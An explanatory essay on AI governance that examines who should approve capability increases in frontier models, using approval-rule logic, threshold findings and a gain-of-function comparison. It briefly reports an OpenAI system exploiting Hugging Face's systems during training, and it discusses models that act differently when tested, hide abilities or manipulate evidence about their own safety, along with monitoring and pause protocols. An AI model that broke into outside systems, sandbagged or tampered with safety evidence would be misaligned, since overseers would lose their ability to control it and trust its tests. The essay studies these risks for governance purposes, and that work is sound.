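# Who Should Approve an AI Capability Increase When the Increase Itself Raises the Stakes

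## The decisions that make a model more capable, and why approving them is difficult

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models. For each model, they decide how much computing power to use, how to train it, and who can use it. Most of these decisions are routine, but a few may produce a system that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or speed up the development of its own successors. Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies that attach stricter conditions to the dangerous decisions, and some of those policies involve a more senior body, such as the board. The decision to build a model is difficult to approve because the company usually doesn't learn how dangerous the model is until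 it has built and tested it.

### The life of a frontier model

A model begins as a plan for a training run. Staff choose its size, its data and its budget of computing power, and executives commit the money. The company can still cancel at fairly low cost because the model doesn't exist yet, but for the same reason it knows least at this stage and has only a forecast to go on. For some years these forecasts were decent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how "scaling laws", which relate a run's inputs to its results, roughly predicted what the run would produce, so a regulator who tracked chips and energy could tell about how big an advance was coming.

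Those forecasts now look less reliable. They rest on pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who planned a run in January 2026 by extending the older line would have underestimated the improvement, though people at OpenAI who knew how the training had changed may well have predicted it better.

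Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss does not show which abilities the model will have. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for loss as a shared yardstick of progress and expected further transformative abilities as it falls, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim (2026), who quotes this passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that loss is difficult to compare across companies because Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), which makes their loss per token look lower than OpenAI's.

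In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the main decision is whether to keep going. Engineers watch the loss and save checkpoints, which are versions of the model partway through training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, good enough to forecast a model's strength at the end of this stage. Testing a raw checkpoint for dangerous abilities is harder because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, therefore called for at least some extra training in both before a full test. If the results are worrying, the company can halt the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or delete the weights, the numbers that make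 up the model, and lose little beyond the money it has spent.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as programming or science problems, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Forecasts from pretraining are not much help in predicting the result. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, so an executive who approved both models on their pretraining figures would have missed the difference between them. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to increase capability through RL instead.

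Unlike in pretraining, the model runs code and uses tools during RL, sometimes with a route to the internet, so it can cause harm before training ends. In the summer of 2026, an AI system from OpenAI exploited Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later paused RL for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also delayed its largest planned RL run while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. A small run is probably the closest a company can get to advance knowledge at this stage. A company can stop an RL run as easily as a pretraining run, but stopping it doesn't undo what the model has already done to other people's computers.

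Checkpoints let the company test a model before its training run is complete. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff pick a checkpoint for testing when forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. They run automated tests first, and human experts do slower tests if the results call for it. The slower tests are often the more informative ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated biological attack in which some novices attempt the core steps with the model and others without it, and assessors measure how much more often those with the model succeed. Such a study takes a long time, and if training continues meanwhile, the results apply to an older, weaker model than the current one. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish testing within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully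 tested.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts well before release, and some models are never released. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one and did not plan to release it. Staff learn a lot about a model by working with it every day, and they also use it to help develop its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building the next version of themselves. A company can quickly cut off access to a model, but it would find it much harder to remove the code the model has written or the research ideas that have already gone into the next training run.

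Release makes the model available to customers or the public, and the decision covers who gets access and under what safeguards. The company knows more at this point than at any earlier stage. How much it can undo depends on the form of the release. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it and offer a weaker one, though people keep any help they have already received from it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train away the model's refusals, and the company can't recall the copies.

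A model can also become more capable after release, as users find better ways of prompting it and the company adds tools or lets customers train it further. OpenAI's framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it covers significant changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights, as well as new models. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of such improvements had built up. The company used calendar time because, it admitted, it had no measure of how much the improvements added. A model that passed its assessment may therefore be more dangerous months later, even if nobody has trained it since.

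### If-then commitments

Most of the published policies rest on if-then commitments: if a model has ability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay training or release until it does. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Ability X is advising a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Safeguards Y reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice from the product, and make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI published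 its Preparedness Framework that December. Part of the appeal was that people who expected dangerous models soon and people who expected none for decades could accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model has ability X.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company sets in advance. Anthropic's 2025 definition places it where risk would rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards, so the company has to strengthen them once a model reaches it. A threshold can also determine at what stage safeguards become compulsory. Of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

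Safeguards lower the risk through measures such as training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs, monitoring its behaviour and securing its weights. They depend on one another because training a model to refuse does nothing against a thief who has the weights and can train the refusals away. Because the tests are rough and good safeguards take time to build, companies try to act early. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, applies some protections before a model reaches the threshold for them.

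An if-then commitment specifies what must be in place once a model has ability X, but by itself it doesn't establish who decides whether the model has X or who must approve the next step.

### A run that nobody can classify in advance

Suppose a company lets executives approve ordinary training runs but requires the board to approve dangerous ones, meaning runs that produce a model above a capability threshold. In March, the executives forecast that a large run will produce a model below the threshold, so they approve it themselves. In June, the finished model tests above the threshold. The rule therefore required the board's approval in March, when nobody could have known that. The board can still refuse to release the model, but it is too late to prevent the run. The weights already exist and could be stolen, and staff may have been using the model for weeks.

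This is outcome-dependent approval, where the rightful approver depends on how capable the model turns out to be, which makes the rule circular. Sending every run to the board might solve this for a handful of very large runs a year, but it looks less workable for the many smaller steps that now add ability. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, one reason it gave was that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that better models were coming out more often.

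OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August 2026 that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. The discovery came late, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and Astra was already being developed. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

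Saying that a company "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is a weaker claim than saying that the model has crossed it, and companies may have to settle for the weaker claim more often. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In the board example, the tests in June might therefore not settle who should have approved the run in March.

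### Finding, consenting and stopping

Part of the confusion about who should approve a capability increase comes from treating three jobs as one. Someone has to find the facts, including whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to consent to the next step based on those facts, and someone needs the power to stop a step already under way. The same person can do all three jobs, but each has different requirements.

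Finding facts takes expertise and access, and an outsider can do it without any say in what follows. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, and METR used its right to disclose that. Readers therefore got an independent finding they could not fully check. Such an assessment also does not settle whether the company should go ahead.

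That is a matter of consent, and facts alone do not settle it. Two people can agree that a model has a small chance of helping a terrorist and disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk. OpenAI's framework separates the jobs on paper. An internal advisory group assesses the model and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and one designated officer made the final judgement on a model's abilities and also decided whether to deploy it. Joining the jobs is quicker and leaves no doubt about who is responsible, but the people who most feel the pressure to release a model then judge whether it is dangerous, and that pressure may affect their judgement.

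Stopping a run requires speed above all, because a board that meets every few weeks cannot act in time if a model is breaking out of its test environment tonight. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't need to have approved the run or to prove that anything has gone wrong.

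Such a system takes resources even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and reported that the accompanying security work had added great cost and delay to its research. Still, a mistaken approval can do irreversible damage, whereas a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and money, so it seems reasonable to let more people stop a run than may approve one. But restarting it requires new consent from someone who knows what set off the alarm.

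## How an approval rule becomes circular

Better timing wouldn't have helped in the March training run example because the approval rule itself is faulty, as writing it out shows.

Let d be the decision about a run, either "go" or "hold", and let c be the capability of the company's strongest model afterwards. Only a "go" changes c, raising it by an amount that nobody knows in advance. Under the approval rule A(c), the rightful approver is the executives if c is below the capability threshold T, and the board otherwise. A decision is valid only if the body that made it is the rightful approver for the resulting value of c.

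Suppose all the company's existing models are below T. If the executives say "go" and the new model stays below T, they had the authority to decide. If it crosses T, only the board had that authority, but the executives have already carried out the decision. If they say "hold", no new model is built, so c stays below T and the board never gains authority over the decision, however dangerous or valuable the run would have been.

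Suppose the executives bring the run to the board anyway and the board refuses. The run doesn't happen, c stays below T, and A(c) names the executives, so the board had no authority to refuse. The board can therefore validly approve a dangerous run but never validly stop one, presumably the opposite of what anyone drafting such a rule would want.

| Who decides | Decision | Result | Valid under A(c)? |
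|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Go | Below T | Yes |
| Executives | Go | Crosses T | No |
| Executives | Hold | Below T | Yes |
| Board | Go | Below T | No |
| Board | Go | Crosses T | Yes |
| Board | Hold | Below T | No |

The rule could work as a form of liability where the penalty is real and money can compensate for the harm. Executives who would lose their jobs for approving a run that crossed T would take doubtful cases to the board themselves. But the penalty comes after the model exists, and the executives still have to estimate how likely a run is to cross T before deciding whether to take it to the board. If the rule relies on their forecast anyway, the company may as well make the forecast an explicit part of the rule.

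### Two consistent repairs

To make the rule consistent, the choice of approver must depend on something settled before the decision. One option, the ceiling rule, uses the highest level the run could reach given its planned size, data and training method. If that ceiling is above T, the board decides, and its decision stays valid regardless of later test results. Executives can't avoid the board by predicting a modest result.

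Almost any large run could conceivably cross a threshold, so a strict reading of "could" in the ceiling rule sends nearly everything to the board. A company might use computing power as a rough ceiling, but GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss and very different abilities, which suggests that simple proxies can fail badly. If the company instead ignores far-fetched possibilities, "could" comes to mean "has more than some small chance of", and the ceiling rule becomes a rule about probabilities.

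The other option is to make the probability explicit. Under a forecast rule, the board decides whenever q, the probability that the run will cross T if it goes ahead, is above a cutoff. This probability is estimated from what people know before the run. Because q assumes the run goes ahead, the board's veto remains valid even though a vetoed run never crosses T. If a run with q at or below the cutoff crosses T anyway, the executives' approval still stands, but a new decision is needed about what to do with the model.

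### Where to set the cutoff

The cutoff depends on what a review costs and what it can prevent. Let L be the loss from an unprepared crossing, meaning one that happens before adequate safeguards are ready. Let r be the share of that loss that prior review prevents, and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is q·L. With one, it is q·(1 − r)·L, plus R for the review itself. The review is therefore worth having when

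q·r·L > R, or equivalently when q > R/(r·L).

For illustration, if R = 2 and L = 1,000 in any unit of money, and r = 0.1, the review saves 100 whenever the company would otherwise have been unprepared for a crossing, so it pays for itself once q passes 2 percent. A rule that escalates only when a crossing is "more likely than not" sets the cutoff at 50 percent, which is 25 times too high. Under that rule, a run with a 40 percent chance of crossing would skip a review that costs 2 and saves 40 on average.

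People disagree most about L. An executive who expects an embarrassing but containable incident and a safety researcher who expects a pandemic could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. With R and r unchanged, the cutoff moves in inverse proportion:

| Loss from an unprepared crossing (L) | Escalate when q is above |
|---|---|
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

A "more likely than not" cutoff is right only if L is 40, so anyone who defends it has to believe that the loss from an unprepared crossing is just 20 times the cost of a review. If one person puts L at 100 and another at 10,000, both would escalate a run with a 30 percent chance of crossing, and they disagree only about runs between 0.2 and 20 percent. A company that gives the two estimates equal weight should average the losses, not the cutoffs. The average loss is 5,050, which gives a cutoff of about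 0.4 percent, much closer to 0.2 percent than to 20 percent.

One objection is that this hands control to whoever imagines the worst disaster, since a large enough L sends every run to the board. But people can also dispute r and R. If the board would only skim the papers, r might be 0.01, and with L at 1,000 the cutoff would rise to 20 percent. R should also include the value lost when the board wrongly blocks or delays good runs, which could be large in a close race with rivals. People can't settle these disputes with the formula, but they can use it to see which number they disagree about.

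People also can't reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, but with a cutoff this low, a company rarely needs such precision. A company that says it cannot rule out a crossing, as OpenAI said of Astra, would have a hard time arguing that the chance is below 2 percent.

### Five sources of circularity

A forecast rule repairs the logic of A(c), but a company never observes c directly. Someone has to make a finding about it from evidence, someone wrote the rule, and someone appointed the higher approver. Anyone who controls one of these inputs can influence who gets to approve. There are at least five sources of circularity:

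1. The outcome is unknown, as it was when the executives approved the March run.
2. The lower body makes the finding. Anthropic's July 2026 policy automatically requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, the company's periodic account of its models' risks, only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.
3. The approver can change the rule. Executives who need the board's consent above a threshold raise the threshold.
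4. Those whom the approver checks also appoint it. A chief executive picks the committee that rules on the chief executive's own product launches.
5. The evidence comes from the system under review. A model helps to write and grade the tests that decide whether the company may release it.

The unknown outcome is a logical flaw that better drafting can remove. The other four are problems of control, which a company can usually reduce but not remove. For instance, its policy can require someone else's consent for rule changes and appointments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the scaling policy, approve Risk Reports and also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board. The LTBT must also approve the company's choice of outside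 reviewers.

Evidence from the system under review is harder to deal with, because a second approver adds little if both approvers rely on the same tainted results. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. For models capable of automating research, it recommends that developers consider whether this makes much of their key evidence suspect. A separate source of evidence, such as tests that outsiders write and run, would help more than another manager's approval.

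### One finder or several

When the lower body makes the finding, a company can reduce the problem by letting more people make it. Suppose one finder catches 60 percent of crossings and misses 40 percent. If three equally good finders make their mistakes independently, and any one of them can send a run to the board, a dangerous run fails to reach the board only when all three miss it. That happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time.

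Using three finders also causes more false alarms. If each finder wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless runs, the chance that none of the three flags a given harmless run is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the false alarm rate rises from 10 to 27.1 percent.

The cutoff formula helps us judge whether this is a good trade. The example assumes 1,000 runs, of which 20 will cross T, still with R = 2 and r = 0.1. The last three columns, each for a different value of L, show the losses that review prevents minus the cost of all the reviews, excluding the finders' pay.

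| Who can send a run to the board | Crossings missed | False alarms | Net gain, L = 100 | Net gain, L = 1,000 | Net gain, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finder | 40% | 10% | −100 | 980 | 11,780 |
| Two of three finders together | 35.2% | 2.8% | 49 | 1,215 | 12,879 |
| Any one of three finders | 6.4% | 27.1% | −381 | 1,303 | 18,151 |
| No finder: every run goes | 0% | 100% | −1,800 | 0 | 18,000 |

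A committee that votes by majority cuts false alarms sharply but still misses more than a third of crossings, so it is the best choice when the possible loss is small. With L at 1,000, letting any one finder escalate is slightly better. With L at 10,000, it is far better than a majority vote and about as good as sending every run to the board. In the table, the only burden of a false alarm is the review it triggers. In practice, a board that receives many false alarms may stop reading carefully, which lowers r.

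All of this depends on the finders making independent mistakes, which finders in one company probably don't. If all three rely on the same test, they all miss a crossing when that test fails, and the company is back to missing 40 percent. If they act as one person half the time and judge independently the other half, they miss 23.2 percent of crossings, the average of 40 and 6.4, and raise false alarms on about 18.6 percent of harmless runs. Adding one equally fallible but truly independent outsider to three colleagues who always agree reduces missed crossings from 40 percent to 16 percent, while adding a fourth colleague who agrees with them changes nothing. A model that hides its abilities during tests would be especially damaging, since it could simultaneously mislead everyone who relies on those tests.

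Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges it to be so. But outside review is automatically required only if the company also concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. If the company misses the crossing, a finding of significant redaction doesn't trigger the review. The LTBT can still request an outside review itself, without any finding about the threshold.

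### A test case: gain-of-function research

The US government's review of gain-of-function research is a useful test because for years it relied on the funder to make the finding. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger traits, and a small share of them may make a pathogen more dangerous. As with a training run, scientists can't be sure beforehand what they will get. In two studies published in 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in respiratory disease research.

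The debate over such work, together with safety lapses at government laboratories, led the White House to pause funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a special review.

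*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, examined how funding agencies referred research on dangerous pathogens for review. An agency considering a project first decided whether it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that have been made more transmissible or virulent and could probably spread widely and cause serious disease. If the agency decided yes, it referred the project to a review group in its department. The group could review only projects that a funder had referred, and its advice was not binding, so the funder decided both whether a project needed review and whether to fund it.

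Funders referred very few projects to the review group. From 2017 to September 2022 it received three, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three of the four became acceptable for funding after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the other was not funded. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

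The contrast doesn't prove that funders hid anything. Much research on dangerous pathogens does not enhance them, so most of those 200 to 300 may have had no reason to go to the review group. NIAID's own committee could also let researchers avoid the review by removing the risky part of a proposal. Sometimes that would make the experiment safer, as the rule should, and sometimes it might just be a way to avoid scrutiny. Because the review group never saw the proposals that funders didn't refer, nobody can use the number of referrals to estimate how often funders failed to refer proposals that needed review.

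GAO mainly criticized the words "reasonably anticipated", for which the department had set no standard. One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as certain. With the illustrative numbers above, even the looser reading sets the cutoff 25 times too high, and the stricter one would exclude almost every experiment with an uncertain outcome. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, but NIH officials, whose agency was making the findings, thought the criteria were clear enough.

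NIAID, the funder, did more than the wording required, at least on paper. It instructed staff in its own guidance to err on the side of inclusion, and it had a committee review what program officers had flagged. But the department had no assurance that every funder was as careful. GAO also criticised the secrecy of the review group, which did not publish its members' qualifications or how it applied its criteria. Officials said they had to protect members because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research.

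Reform took several attempts. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy that would replace the 2017 guidance a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy sent more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that the policy was much clearer in many ways. He gave it an A minus, though he wanted more information for the public.

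On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, an executive order required OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects in June. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the September deadline passed without a new policy. As of December 2025, the department had still not acted on GAO's recommendations from almost three years earlier, including one to define "reasonably anticipated".

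The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. A funder can assess what the research "seeks" and forecast its risk before approving it, but what it "achieves" depends on the result. An experiment can therefore turn out to have been forbidden after a funder properly approved it.

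The policy sensibly requires the lead researcher to halt ongoing work immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours if the work may meet the definition of banned research. Failure to recognise and report the problem can lead to penalties, including the loss of federal money for up to five years, so researchers who get an unlucky result have a good reason to report it. The halt also creates a decision point partway through the research, somewhat like the staged approval of drug trials.

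A separate category covers research that could potentially produce one of the outcomes. A single independent body reviews these projects before a funder may support them. The U.S. government now defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, and excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. That is a lower bar than "more likely than not", and it addresses part of GAO's complaint. The definition still gives no number, so a 2 percent chance could fall on either side of it. The policy also does not define "substantial risk", the term that separates banned projects from reviewable ones.

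More parties also have to look for proposals that need review. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, their institution must certify the answer, and the funder must look for cases that both have missed. This resembles the rule that any one of three can escalate, but the three are far from independent because they all rely on the researcher's own description of the experiment. The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative statements each year. If an audit catches 60 percent of the errors it looks at, auditing a quarter of the statements finds only 15 percent of the remaining errors. The audits may be more useful for estimating how many cases were missed, which the 2017 system couldn't do. If auditors check 250 of 1,000 negative statements and find three errors, there are probably about a dozen in all. An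 AI company could do the same by having outsiders recheck a random sample of the models it has judged to be below a threshold.

Scientists have already raised the problem of false alarms. ASM (2026), a professional society for microbiologists, argued that the broad categories would impede work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, said the policy could end up anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start in mid-November 2026, so there is little experience with the policy yet.

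The funder still makes the final decision on projects that need review, because the new independent body only makes a recommendation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would set up a Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO describes the bills introduced in both chambers in March 2025 as creating an independent board that would review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. Such a board could refuse a project that the funder wanted to support, which neither the 2017 review group nor the new advisory body can do.

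## Who finds that a threshold has been crossed, and on what evidence

A threshold finding is the formal judgement that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold. AI companies, like the agencies that fund pathogen research, usually make the first finding about their own projects. The evidence rarely settles the matter, so a lot depends on what the company does when in doubt.

### How a company reaches a finding

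Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, specialists in each risk evaluate the models and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal comments, including any objections from specialists, only after those two have approved the report.

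The specialists combine tests with less formal evidence. When METR (2026), an outside evaluator, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

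Tests are better at clearing weak models than at proving that strong ones are dangerous. If a model fails tasks much easier than the dangerous task, it is probably below the threshold. Once it passes them, the tests are what researchers call saturated, and can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, because running a real research programme takes more than passing a test. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its August 2026 assessment because its task-based tests were beginning to saturate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

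A model that fails a capability test may still have the capability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought the resulting risk was low. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the misalignment assessment in a section included in the report, which is a small example of evidence that comes from the system under review.

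Tests don't cover everything a threshold describes, so experts have to judge the rest. The people who know the model best are usually the ones who built it, and they may disagree with one another.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the finding depends on where the burden of proof lies. A company can treat a model as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise, or as above it until someone rules that out. If crossing the threshold sends the decision to a higher approver, how often that approver is involved can depend more on this choice than on the threshold itself.

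Suppose a company assesses ten models and its evidence leaves the following chances that each has crossed:

| Chance that the model has crossed | Number of models | Expected crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose also that a crossing counts as shown when its probability is at least 90 percent, and as ruled out when its probability is below 5 percent. If a model goes to the board only when someone shows a crossing, the board reviews only the last model and misses 1.14 of the 2.09 expected crossings, or more than half. If a model goes to the board unless someone rules a crossing out, the board reviews six models and misses only 0.04 of a crossing on average, but about four of the six had not crossed the threshold.

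The gap between the two rules widens as the tests get worse. If the tests were useless, each of the ten models would have a 21 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, so the first rule would send none of them to the board and the second would send all ten. Executives who would rather avoid the board therefore benefit from poor tests under the first rule and from good tests under the second.

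By the cutoff formula, the second rule is better where a review is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. But as tests saturate, a company may be unable to rule out a crossing for any new model, and the threshold then stops distinguishing between models. That may be acceptable for a few large models a year, since the board could review them all, but frequent small updates would probably overwhelm it.

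### Claude Opus 4: doubt treated as a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed this threshold, as it had for previous models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so.

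Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least this strong. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls for the model's weights.

Precaution was fairly easy here because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and could release the model on schedule. If it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could remove the safeguards. A company would probably find it harder to act on the same doubt if that meant months of delay or handing the decision to someone else. OpenAI faced a harder version of this choice when it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

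### Claude Opus 4.6: a correct finding with weak support

The threshold for AI research was harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. If the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

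Anthropic did much of that work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the finding. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, because the finding matters less if the company does similar safety work either way.

METR (2026) then reviewed a broader argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Its criticisms included:

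- The results of a staff survey were little help in judging the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give accurate answers to such surveys.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

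METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic's finding was therefore probably correct, but an approver in February could not have used the evidence that persuaded METR in May. A lack of public reports would not help with a decision about training or internal use, because the public would not yet have had access to the model.

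### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

METR's point about acceleration matters more under the newer threshold. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives two ways to meet it. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

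1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
2. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
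3. It must seem likely that progress will accelerate even further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. These gains multiply from year to year, so a company that doubled its rate would achieve the equivalent of roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

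Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic clarified in April 2026 after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for computing power to run an experiment, which may then fail.

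The three conditions set different standards of proof. Automation only has to be a plausible cause, while further acceleration has to seem likely. The policy doesn't define how probable an outcome must be for someone to "expect" it, the same gap that GAO criticised in "reasonably anticipated". Two executives could see the same forecast of a 30 percent chance of doubling and disagree about whether they "expect" it. The threshold also counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so in practice the burden of proof falls on whoever believes the company has crossed it.

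### August 2026: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote in the public version that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

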